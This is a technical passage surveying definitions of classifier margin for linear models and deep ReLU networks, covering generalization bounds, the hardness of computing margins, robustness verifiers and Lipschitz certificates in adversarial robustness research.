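# Why deep nonlinear networks have no agreed definition of margin, and what this means for the theory of adversarial robustness

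## Margin for linear classifiers and the jobs it does

The margin of a classifier is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier would change its answer. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, a short formula gives this distance. The same quantity appears in upper bounds on how many mistakes the classifier makes on new data, and the usual training method pushes it towards its maximum. Deep neural networks have boundaries with more complicated shapes, and researchers use "margin" to refer to several different quantities for them. Nobody has shown that any one of these quantities has all the properties of the linear margin. This matters most for adversarial robustness, the study of how well classifiers handle inputs altered on purpose to cause mistakes.

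### Classifiers, networks and attacks

A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and assigns it to a class. With two classes, +1 and −1, it usually computes a single number, the score f(x), and predicts the class that matches the score's sign. With more classes, it computes a score for each and picks the highest. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes, which for two classes is where f(x) = 0.

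A linear classifier has the score f(x) = w·x + b. The weight vector w has one number per input coordinate, w·x is the sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and b shifts the boundary away from the origin. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in general.

A ReLU network stacks several such steps. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, and each layer except the last then replaces negative results with zero, an operation called ReLU (rectified linear unit). The network would be a single linear function without this operation, which makes it linear only within separate regions of the input space. When the input moves from one region to another, some units switch on or off and the slope of the score changes.

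Training means choosing the weights. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong or uncertain answer, and gradient descent lowers the total penalty by repeatedly moving the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it fastest. A common loss for two classes is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y f(x))), where y is the correct label. It shrinks towards zero as y f(x) grows but never reaches it, so increasing y f(x) always lowers the loss further.

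A classifier that is accurate on ordinary inputs can still fail on inputs altered to fool it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) studied small, worst-case changes to inputs that make a model answer wrongly, often with high confidence. In one case they changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an image network, by altering each pixel by no more than the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

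Measuring a change requires a norm, which is a rule for assigning a size to a vector. Three norms are common. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The max norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among the entries, so limiting it to ε lets an attacker move every coordinate by up to ε. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries.

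Adversarial training is the standard defence. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, δ for the perturbation, ε for the attacker's budget and E for the average over examples. The inner maximisation is a search for the most damaging perturbation of each input, and the outer minimisation is a search for weights that keep the loss low under those perturbations. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at scale for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and pulls the result back inside the budget. Their runs from random starting points ended at similar loss values, but the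 researchers accepted that there might still be isolated, much worse perturbations that the method does not find.

### From the score to the distance

Ng and Ma (2019), in *CS229 Lecture Notes*, distinguish two meanings of margin that people conflate in everyday usage. The functional margin of a linear classifier on an example (x, y) is y(w·x + b), the score signed so that it is positive when the answer is correct. This is the two-class form of the output margin, which for several classes is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The geometric margin is the distance from x to the decision boundary, with the same sign convention.

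The derivation takes three steps. First, w points at right angles to the boundary: if p and q both lie on it, then w·p + b = 0 and w·q + b = 0, and subtracting gives w·(p − q) = 0. So the shortest way from x to the boundary runs along w. Now take an example with y = +1 and walk a distance γ against w, which leads to the point x − γw/‖w‖₂. Finally, ask for the γ at which the score there is zero. Since w·w = ‖w‖₂², the condition reads w·x + b − γ‖w‖₂ = 0, and so γ = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂. For an example with y = −1 the sign flips. With b = 0 the formula for both cases is

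margin = y(w·x)/‖w‖₂

The margin of a classifier on a whole training set is the smallest of these values over its examples.

For w = (3, 4), x = (2, 1), y = +1 and b = 0, the score is 3·2 + 4·1 = 10. The length of w is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the Euclidean margin is 10/5 = 2. The nearest boundary point is (0.8, −0.6), which has score zero and lies at distance 2 from x.

If an attacker may instead move each coordinate by up to ε, the best move is to lower both by ε. This lowers the score by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε, so the score reaches zero at ε = 10/7, or about 1.43, at the point (4/7, −3/7). The score is now divided by ‖w‖₁ = 7 instead of ‖w‖₂ = 5.

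For any norm on perturbations, the margin is y(w·x + b)/‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗, the dual norm of w, is the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has size at most 1. The dual norm is the most an attacker can lower the score per unit of perturbation size. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, and the max norm and ‖·‖₁ are each other's duals. If the attacker has a limit on the total change, ‖δ‖₁, the divisor is therefore the largest weight, 4, and the margin is 10/4 = 2.5.

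Multiplying w by 10 changes one row of the following table.

| | w = (3, 4) | w = (30, 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 100 |
| Euclidean margin | 10/5 = 2 | 100/50 = 2 |
| Margin against per-coordinate attacks | 10/7 | 100/70 = 10/7 |

The margin of a linear classifier has five useful properties. It equals the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction, it does not depend on the scale of the weights, it can be computed with a one-line formula, it appears in bounds on test error, and gradient descent maximises it. Any proposed definition of margin for a deep network can be judged by whether it has the same properties.

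### The smallest perturbation that fools the classifier

A perturbation δ changes a linear score by w·δ at every input. The largest reduction in y(w·x + b) from a perturbation of size at most ε is therefore ε‖w‖∗. No perturbation smaller than the margin can change the sign of the score, and one equal to the margin can move the input exactly onto the decision boundary, so the margin is a complete measure of robustness at that input and in that norm.

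The same reasoning identifies the most robust linear classifier on a given training set. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) restates a result from the robust-optimisation literature. Suppose the data are linearly separable, meaning that some hyperplane puts every training example on its correct side. Then the classifier that tolerates the largest perturbation of every training example is also the one with the largest margin, and the one with the smallest ‖w‖∗ among those with y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 on every example. The proof replaces "for all δ" with the worst δ, which turns the robustness condition into y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖∗, and then divides by ‖w‖∗. By itself, the result guarantees robustness only in the neighbourhoods of the training examples, not on new inputs.

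It also removes the need to search for the worst perturbation, which is the inner part of adversarial training. For a linear classifier, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with ε‖w‖∗ subtracted from y(w·x + b). Charles, Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data*, build on this closed form to analyze how fast adversarial training reaches a large margin.

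A linear classifier can be highly accurate and still have a small margin, especially when inputs have many coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if w has n entries of average size m, changing each coordinate by at most ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even when ε is fixed. Their example is a linear classifier trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of images in which the researchers had shifted every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.25 in the worst direction.

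### Scale and computation

A two-class prediction depends only on the sign of the score, so (w, b) and (10w, 10b) define the same classifier. As Ng and Ma note, scaling up w and b can therefore increase the functional margin without limit while leaving every prediction unchanged. Dividing the functional margin by the norm of w makes it independent of this scaling. A measure of robustness needs this independence, since otherwise rescaling alone could make a classifier appear more robust.

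The free scale also helps in finding the best classifier. One can choose it so that the training example nearest the boundary has functional margin exactly 1. The geometric margin is then 1/‖w‖₂, and the widest margin belongs to the shortest w:

minimise ½‖w‖₂² subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the max-margin problem, and its solution is the support vector machine that Cortes and Vapnik presented in 1995. Only the support vectors, the examples with functional margin exactly 1, determine the solution, so removing an example further from the boundary would not change it. When no hyperplane separates the classes, a soft-margin version lets some examples have a margin below 1 and adds a penalty for each shortfall.

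Computing the margin of a given linear classifier on an input takes one dot product, one norm and one division. Finding the largest margin is a convex quadratic problem with linear constraints, so standard software can find the true optimum efficiently. Faghri and colleagues observe that estimating the margin by attacking the classifier requires an optimisation for each attack and more implementation choices.

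### Test error

Cortes and Vapnik used support vectors to give an early explanation of why a wide margin on the training data might matter for new data. If the optimal hyperplane separates the training data without errors, the expected probability of an error on a test example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples. The number of input coordinates does not appear in this bound.

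Later bounds use the margin directly. Bartlett and Shawe-Taylor proved the first in 1999, and Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, closed the question of its exact form. Scale the inputs so that none has Euclidean length above 1, and fix w at length 1. Suppose all n training examples have margin above γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set,

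test error ≤ c · [ ln(eγ²n)/(γ²n) + ln(e/p)/n ]

for some constant c. If the inputs have length up to R, γ/R takes the place of γ, because stretching the data stretches every margin with it. If a share s of the training examples has margin γ or less, s itself joins the bound, along with a term of order √(s·ln(e/s)/(γ²n)) and a small one for p.

The bound depends on the product γ²n, so halving the margin has about the same effect as discarding three quarters of the data. The number of coordinates again does not appear. Because the theorem does not specify c, it gives the way error scales with margin but no usable percentage for a particular classifier. The scaling cannot be improved, because Grønlund and colleagues had proved a matching lower bound in 2020. For some data distributions, a classifier with these margins does err this much more on new data than on its training set.

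The bound holds because a classifier with a wide margin can be rounded without changing its predictions on most examples. The proof compresses w at random into k dimensions and rounds the result to a grid. If k is of order 1/γ², up to a logarithm, the compression changes the margins of most examples by less than γ/2, so most examples with margin γ stay on the same side of the boundary. This reduces the infinitely many classifiers to a finite list of about e^(ck). A wider margin allows a coarser grid and therefore a shorter list, which makes it less likely that a bad classifier on the list fits the training data by luck.

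### What gradient descent finds

None of this would matter much for ordinary training if one had to ask for a large margin explicitly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that one does not. Their theorem concerns a linear classifier without the shift b, linearly separable data and a smooth loss that falls off exponentially, such as the logistic loss. From any starting point, and with any fixed step size below a known limit, the weights after t steps of gradient descent satisfy

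w(t) = ŵ log t + a remainder that grows at most like log log t

where ŵ is the solution of the max-margin problem. The direction w(t)/‖w(t)‖₂ therefore converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, although the margin appears nowhere in the loss. Implicit bias is the general name for this tendency of a training algorithm to pick out particular solutions among the many that fit the data.

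The logistic loss never reaches zero, so on separable data gradient descent keeps lengthening w forever. Each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly as e^(−y w·x), so the contributions become more unequal as w grows. Suppose two examples have margins 1 and 2 in the current direction. When ‖w‖₂ is 10, the nearer example contributes e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as much as the other. In the limit only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction of w, and w becomes a combination of them with non-negative coefficients. The first-order conditions for the max-margin problem, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, require a solution to have this form. Because the problem is convex, a point that meets those conditions is the optimum.

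The training loss falls like 1/t, but the gap to the maximum margin shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. A practitioner who stops when the loss looks negligible may still be well short of the maximum margin.

The result also depends on the algorithm. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues on a small synthetic dataset, the optimiser Adam had not reached the Euclidean max-margin direction after two million passes over the data, whereas plain gradient descent was approaching it. Faghri and colleagues found that, for linear classifiers under an exponential loss, gradient descent leads to the classifier most robust to Euclidean perturbations. Coordinate descent, which changes one weight at a time, leads to the one most robust to perturbations limited in each coordinate, and stepping by the sign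 of the gradient leads to the one most robust to perturbations limited in total change. In their tests on synthetic data, these differences grew as the ratio of coordinates to examples rose.

Even a linear classifier therefore has one margin per norm, and a single number does all five jobs only when the norms agree. They agree when the attacks are Euclidean and the classifier is trained by gradient descent. For the per-coordinate attacks common in work on images, the formula and the robustness guarantee still hold with ‖w‖₁ in the denominator, but gradient descent maximises the Euclidean margin rather than the one that determines robustness to these attacks.

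### What changes with a nonlinear network

The distance to the decision boundary can still be defined for deep networks. *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning* (Guo and Zhang, 2021) defines it for any two-class classifier as the size of the smallest perturbation z for which f(x) and f(x + z) have opposite signs. This distance still measures robustness by construction, and it still doesn't change under any rescaling that leaves the predictions the same. But the one-line formula for linear classifiers no longer applies, and Guo and Zhang call it "very challenging, if not impossible" to derive an analytic expression for the distance in a deep network.

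Faghri and colleagues identify where the argument for linear classifiers fails in ReLU networks. For a linear classifier, a given perturbation changes the score by the same amount at every input, so the worst score within a budget ε is the current score minus ε‖w‖∗. In a ReLU network, the slope changes from one linear region to another, so the slope at x may not describe the route to the boundary. The linear argument still holds if the network is linear across the whole neighbourhood that the attacker can reach, which is a strong assumption.

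A deep network also has no single vector w to divide by. In a ReLU network of L layers without shift terms, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the score by c to the power L. Dividing by a suitable power of the size of the weights corrects for this, but the result need not be a distance between inputs. Soudry and colleagues met the same difficulty when studying training. Related work suggested to them that gradient descent on such networks also favours a max-margin solution, measured by the size of the weights. They wrote that it was not yet clear in general how this preference shows up in the function the network computes. In nonlinear networks, many different solutions tie for the maximum.

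Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Between the 400th and 4,000th passes over the data, the loss on held-out images rose from 0.77 to 1.18, while the error rate fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%. In a linear classifier, a slowly growing margin produces this pattern, because the boundary improves while the weights get longer, which increases the loss on the remaining mistakes. For the network, they could say only that "some sort of margin" might be improving. In a nonlinear network, one quantity no longer does all five jobs, and a quantity that training increases need not be the distance an attacker has to move an input to change its classification.

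## Margin as the distance from an input to the decision boundary

The distance from an input to the decision boundary needs no new definition for deep networks. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, give one that covers every classifier. A classifier divides the input space into regions, one for each class. If ŷ(x) is the predicted class at x, the input-space margin is

d(x) = inf { ‖z‖ : ŷ(x + z) ≠ ŷ(x) }

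This is the size of the smallest perturbation z that changes the prediction. The formula uses an infimum (inf) instead of a minimum because a point exactly on the boundary may still belong to the old class, in which case an attacker has to go slightly past it. Szegedy and colleagues had earlier used the same expression to define a classifier's robustness at x. Wu and Yu prove that it equals the distance from x to the boundary. They argue that a perturbation changes the prediction exactly when it moves x out of its region, and the shortest way out ends at the region's edge.

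The input-space margin is therefore well defined for any network in any norm, and it equals the network's robustness at that input. It depends only on the decision regions, so two networks that classify every input the same way have the same margins, even if their weights and scores differ. Wu and Yu also give the margin a sign, so that a misclassified input's margin is minus its distance to the boundary.

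The definition does not give theorists a formula like the linear one that they could use to connect the margin to test error and to training. Proofs show that a formula that can be computed quickly for deep networks is very unlikely to exist.

### Why exact computation is hard

We could find the margin at x to any desired precision by trying larger and smaller values of ε, if we had an algorithm that could decide whether any perturbation of size at most ε changes the prediction. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that questions of this type about ReLU networks are NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a method that always finds solutions in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) would give such a method for every problem in the class NP. Most theorists expect that no such method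 exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU is enough to compute

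1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. The output adds up these values. It equals the number of clauses exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula, so a fast way to verify what outputs a network can produce would also be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

Network inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, which stand for neither true nor false. Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude these values. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found that the units let every value between 0 and 1 through. They repaired the proof and then showed that a single hidden layer is enough. For a formula with n variables, their network computes

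N(x) = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Two ReLUs produce each absolute value. As long as all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the first sum is at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every input is exactly 0 or 1. The second sum takes something away for every false clause. So N(x) can reach n/2 only at a satisfying assignment.

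This construction shows that computing the margin of such networks is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT. Let a classifier answer +1 when N(x) is at least n/2 and −1 otherwise, and take the input whose coordinates are all ½, where N is 0. The inputs within ½ of it in the max norm are exactly those with every coordinate between 0 and 1, so the margin at this input in that norm is ½ if the formula has a solution and more than ½ if it has none.

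Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty to the number of ReLUs. Once it is settled which ReLUs are on and which are off, the network is linear and the problem is easy. But each additional ReLU doubles the number of on/off patterns, so 300 ReLUs allow about 10⁹⁰ patterns. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, the problem can be solved in polynomial time. Without that limit, it is NP-hard even if each weight must be zero, one fixed positive number or one fixed negative number.

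### Why approximation is hard too

An approximate margin would serve most purposes, but Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that it can also be hard to compute. For a network with n neurons and perturbations measured by ‖·‖₁, the total change to the input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of roughly ln n of the true margin unless P = NP. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9.

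The proof starts from the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets, out of a collection of d, that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, and all inputs start at 0. A set counts as chosen once its input rises above 1 − 1/d. For each element, a unit takes the maximum over the sets that contain it and is positive if at least one of them has been chosen. The output is the minimum over all elements, so it is positive only when the chosen sets cover everything. The smallest attack raises one input for each set in the smallest cover, so the margin is (1 − 1/d) times the number of sets in that cover. An algorithm that approximated the margin well would approximate set cover equally well, and earlier theorems rule that out.

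Both proofs imply that, unless P = NP, no formula for the margin that is valid for all ReLU networks can be computed as quickly as the linear one, because such a formula would be a polynomial-time algorithm. But the proofs use networks built to make the problem hard, so they do not show that the margin of a network trained on photographs is hard to compute.

### Bounds from attacks and verifiers

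Researchers can still bound the margin from above and below. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of size 0.3 proves that the margin is at most 0.3, but a failed attack proves nothing. A verifier provides a lower bound by certifying that no perturbation below a stated size changes the prediction. Guo and Zhang recommend using both attacks and verifiers to find the range in which the margin lies, and describe accurate approximation as an open problem.

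Given enough time, a complete verifier can narrow the range containing the margin as far as the user likes. Reluplex, built by Katz and colleagues, extends a standard algorithm for linear problems and splits a ReLU into its on and off cases only when it has to. They ran it on a network with 300 ReLUs from an aircraft collision-avoidance system. At one input, it needed 24 seconds to find a perturbation of at most 0.05 per coordinate that changed the network's answer, and 609 seconds to prove that none existed within 0.025. The margin at that input therefore lies between 0.025 and 0.05. At another input, it took 6 seconds to prove that none existed within 0.01, and four hours to prove the same for 0.1.

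Those figures date from 2017, and verifiers have improved since. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) names β-CROWN, which splits the problem according to the sign of a neuron's output, as one of the more scalable methods, but still describes complete verification as infeasible for networks of the size in common use.

Incomplete verifiers are much faster, but their lower bound may fall well short of the margin. Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, works in four steps:

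1. For a given budget ε, it computes a range from l to u for the value entering each ReLU.
2. A ReLU whose range is entirely positive is always on, and one whose range is entirely negative is always off. Both are linear.
3. For every other ReLU, it draws two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l), one below the function and one above it. If l = −1 and u = 3, the lines are ¾y and ¾(y + 1).
4. The network's score now lies between two linear functions of the input. The dual-norm formula for linear classifiers gives the lowest value that the lower one can take within the budget. If that value is positive, ε is certified, and the program tries a larger one.

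On small networks, the certified sizes came within a factor of two to three of the exact minimum, and Fast-Lin was more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex. It handled networks with up to seven layers and more than 10,000 neurons in tens of seconds.

The space between the parallel lines makes the bound looser, which complicates comparisons between networks. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, Weng and colleagues certified average lower bounds of 0.018 per pixel for a three-layer network and 0.007 for a four-layer one, when the attacker aimed for the class with the second-highest score. Lower bounds alone cannot show whether the deeper network has smaller margins or the bound is simply looser for it.

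### Replacing the network with its tangent

A cheaper approach is to treat the network as linear near x. To first order, a small perturbation z changes the score to f(x) + ∇f(x)·z, where ∇f(x), the gradient, lists the slope of f along each coordinate. Setting this to zero and looking for the smallest z repeats the calculation for a linear classifier with ∇f(x) in place of w. The result is

linearised distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖∗

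with the dual norm in the denominator, as before. It takes one evaluation of the network and one of its gradient. For a linear classifier it is exact.

For other classifiers, it can be too large or too small, even when the input has only one coordinate. All three scores in the table are negative below 0 and positive above 0, so the boundary is at 0 and the true distance is |x|. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and +1.

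| Score f | Input x | f(x) | Slope at x | Linearised distance | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| x³ | 2 | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 2 |
| tanh(5x) | 1 | 0.9999 | 0.0009 | about 1,100 | 1 |

The tangent to x³ at x = 2 reaches zero before the boundary at x = 0, because the curve flattens on the way there. Since tanh(5x) is almost flat at x = 1 and falls steeply only near 0, its tangent at x = 1 reaches zero far past the boundary.

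The three scores define the same classifier and give the same margin at every input. The linearised distance differs because it depends on how the score rises and falls, which has no effect on the predictions. For the same reason, theorists have had trouble connecting the true distance to training. Gradient descent minimises the loss, which depends on scores, and a nonlinear network, unlike a linear classifier, has no fixed rate for converting scores into distances. At x = 2 with the correct label +1, the logistic loss is 0.127 for the first score, 0.0003 for the second and 0.313 for the third, although the distance to the boundary is 2 in each case.

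DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published in 2016, takes the linearised step, computes a new tangent at the point it reaches, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Repetition helps for x³ because each step covers a third of the remaining distance, so the total approaches 2. It doesn't help for tanh(5x), because the first step crosses the boundary and lands near −1,100, where the attack stops. The resulting perturbation changes the prediction but is about 1,100 times larger than necessary.

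DeepFool does better on real networks. Brau and colleagues ran it on four image classifiers and compared its perturbations with the smallest found by any of three attacks, including DeepFool. For images fairly close to the boundary, DeepFool's perturbations were 22% to 30% longer on average. But the researchers point out that DeepFool doesn't guarantee a perturbation close to the shortest for an individual input, since it only ensures that the final point has a different class.

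### A guaranteed estimate close to the boundary

Brau and colleagues obtained a guarantee by using only the direction of the gradient. They start at x, move in a straight line in the direction that lowers the score fastest, and search for the first point where the score is zero. The distance to that point is t(x). On the one-dimensional examples this gives the correct answers, 2 and 1, because the only way to the boundary is along the line. With more coordinates the line may miss the nearest boundary point, so t(x) can be larger than the true distance but never smaller.

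Their theorem limits the error for two-class classifiers and Euclidean distance:

t(x)/ρ ≤ d(x) ≤ t(x)

for a chosen ρ between √2 and 2. It has four conditions. The score must be smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order. The boundary must be closed and bounded, and the gradient must not be zero anywhere on it. Finally, x must lie within some distance σ of the boundary. A smaller ρ gives a tighter estimate but also a smaller σ.

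The proof uses two facts about smooth boundaries. First, the gradient at a boundary point is perpendicular to the boundary, and if x is near the boundary, the gradient at x points in almost the same direction as the gradient at the nearest boundary point. Second, a small piece of a smooth boundary is nearly flat, so it fits between two close parallel planes. A line from x toward the boundary in a nearly perpendicular direction passes through both planes, so it soon crosses the boundary. The distance σ from the boundary within which this argument works depends on the smallest gradient there divided by the largest curvature of the score. σ is unlimited for a linear score, which has no curvature, and may be tiny for a score that bends sharply.

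Standard ReLU networks do not meet the smoothness condition, because their slope jumps when a unit switches on or off. Brau and colleagues reply that in practice the network can be treated as a rounded version of some smooth function. More seriously, nobody can compute σ for a real network, so they estimated it from data. With ρ at about 1.46, the estimate was 0.59 for a network trained on MNIST and 0.13 for one trained on CIFAR-10, in both cases about half the average distance of the tested images from the boundary. Across the four datasets, only 11% to 16% of the tested images lay within the estimated σ, even though the test had already left out images far from the boundary, so the guarantee applies mainly to inputs that the network already comes close to misclassifying. For two of the networks, attacks succeeded on a few images where the estimate had ruled them out.

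### Choosing a norm and handling several classes

Even with unlimited computing power, reducing "the margin of a network" to a single number would require several choices. One is the norm, which can reverse a comparison between classifiers. For example, suppose two classifiers have the scores x₁ + x₂ and x₁. At the input (2, 1), their Euclidean margins are 3/√2, or about 2.12, and 2, so the first is more robust. Against an attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε, the margins are 1.5 and 2, so the second is more robust.

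The distance also depends on which inputs are allowed. Pixel values in a digital image lie between fixed limits, often in 256 steps, so the nearest boundary point may not be a valid image. Brau and colleagues ignore these restrictions to keep the analysis manageable. The distance they estimate is therefore a lower bound on the distance to the nearest valid image that the network classifies differently.

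With several classes, the distance to each competing class is measured from the input to the nearest point where that class's score ties with the predicted class's score. The margin is the smallest of these distances. The nearest competitor is not always the class with the second-highest score. Suppose class A trails the predicted class by 1 point and class B trails it by 2. If an attacker can close A's gap at 1 point per unit of distance and B's at 4 points per unit, then A is 1 unit away and B is 0.5 units away.

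Brau and colleagues measured how much this affects the estimated distance. They compared a single search directed at the class with the second-highest score with a more accurate method that searches separately for every competing class. On a German traffic sign dataset with 43 classes, the single search found the boundary at an average distance of 2.22, and the separate searches found it at 1.67. On MNIST, which has 10 classes, the averages were 1.65 and 1.47.

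### Minimum or average over the data

A network has a margin at every input, so describing the whole network with one number requires choosing how to combine them. The theorems on linear classifiers mostly use the minimum over the training set, which a single unusual or mislabelled example can determine. The average describes typical inputs but can hide a few with very small margins.

Suppose one classifier has margins of 0.1, 5, 5 and 5 on four examples, and another has a margin of 1 on all four. The first has the larger average margin, but the second has the larger minimum. If an attacker can perturb each input by up to a budget of ε = 0.5, the first classifier gets 75% right and the second gets 100%. At a budget of 2, the first still gets 75% right, but the second gets none. Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of examples with a margin above ε, so comparing the classifiers at every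 budget requires the whole distribution of margins. If misclassified examples count as having zero margin, the average margin equals the area under the curve of robust accuracy plotted against ε.

Wu and Yu found that standard training can raise the minimum margin while lowering the average margin. They first trained a linear classifier on the 0s and 1s in MNIST, which a hyperplane can separate, so they could compute every margin exactly. The minimum margin rose towards that of the support vector machine, as the theorem of Soudry and colleagues predicts. The average margin fell sharply in the first few passes over the data and kept falling even after the classifier had stopped making training errors. The boundary moved closer to most examples as it shifted away from the hardest ones.

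The same pattern appeared in six further models: a linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. Wu and Yu conclude that standard training improves accuracy by enlarging the minimum margin but reduces robustness, which they think the average margin reflects better. They also note that accuracy and robustness do not always conflict, for example on highly symmetric data. When they added a term to the training objective that rewards a large average margin, the average margin rose.

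Wu and Yu's evidence is strongest for the linear classifiers. They could not compute distances for the networks, so they estimated them. For each competing class, they divided the gap between the predicted class's score and that class's score by an estimate of how fast the gap can change near the input, and they kept the smallest result. According to the workshop version of the paper, they did this for 500 randomly chosen examples and took the steepest gradient among about 50,000 points sampled around each. If a network becomes steeper somewhere in that neighbourhood, the estimate falls even if the boundary stays where it is, so some of the decline in the average could come from the method of measurement.

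Their results for the convolutional network on MNIST show how large the uncertainty is. After standard training, 87.5% of test images withstood projected gradient descent with a Euclidean budget of 2. If those images really had margins of at least 2, the average over the test set would be at least about 1.75, but the estimated average was 1.01. Either the attack missed perturbations that would have worked, or the estimate was much too low. The attack likely missed some, because robust accuracy fell only from 90.5% to 87.5% as the budget doubled from 1 to 2. For the network with one hidden layer, robust accuracy fell from 49% to 5% over the same range, and the attack results roughly agree with the estimated margin.

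## Margin as the output score divided by the network's sensitivity

Wu and Yu estimate the distance to the boundary by dividing the gap between two scores by a rough figure for how fast that gap can shrink as the input moves. Replacing the rough figure with a proven upper limit turns the estimate into a guaranteed minimum distance. The difficulty is finding a limit that is valid, small and easy to compute.

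### From scores to distances

Let m(x) be the output margin at an input x, the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Computing it takes one evaluation of the network, but it is measured in units of score rather than distance. As with a linear classifier, multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 multiplies every output margin by 10 without moving the boundary. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with controlled sensitivity, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a large output margin can be. A standard 56-layer network had an output margin of 10.2 on one CIFAR-10 photograph, but moving the image by a Euclidean distance of about 0.07 reduced the margin to zero.

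A Lipschitz constant supplies the missing exchange rate between scores and distances. If L is a Lipschitz constant of a two-class score f, then |f(x + z) − f(x)| ≤ L‖z‖ for every perturbation z. The score is zero on the boundary, so a perturbation that reaches the boundary must change the score by |f(x)|. Its size is therefore at least |f(x)|/L:

d(x) ≥ |f(x)| / L

Rescaling the last layer multiplies the output score and the network's Lipschitz constant L by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. This ratio is a lower bound on the margin, the distance from the input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier, the smallest valid L is ‖w‖∗, the dual norm of the weights, and the bound equals the margin.

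With several classes, L limits the Euclidean length of the change in the whole list of scores per unit of change in the input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the bound then becomes m(x)/(√2·L). The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes the gap lowers the top score and raises its rival by equal amounts. If the two scores are 5 and 3 and L is 1, this change moves each score by 1 and has length √2, so the certificate is about 1.41.

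Such a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. When a network misclassifies x, the same calculation with the predicted class in place of the correct one guarantees that the mistake persists throughout the neighbourhood. Overestimating L leaves the certificate valid but shrinks the neighbourhood it covers, while an underestimate makes the certificate false.

### Sensitivity near one input

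A network may be steep in one place and flat in another, so a limit that holds only near x can be much smaller than one that holds everywhere. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a bound of this local kind for networks with smooth scores. Let c be the predicted class and j a rival, with scores f_c and f_j. For a radius R, let Lⱼ(R) be the steepest slope of f_c − f_j, measured in the dual norm, at any point within R of x. Then no perturbation smaller than

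min { (f_c(x) − f_j(x)) / Lⱼ(R) over all rivals j, R }

changes the prediction. The proof follows the straight path from x to the perturbed input. The gap can close by at most Lⱼ(R) per unit of distance, as long as the path stays within R of x. Beyond R the slopes are unknown, so the guarantee cannot exceed R. A small R keeps the slope low but also caps the result, so one tries different values and keeps the best.

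The three one-dimensional scores from the discussion of linearised distance show the difference between a local and a global constant.

| Score f | Input x | Linearised distance | Bound from the global constant | Bound from local constants | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x³ | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |
| tanh(5x) | 1 | about 1,100 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1 |

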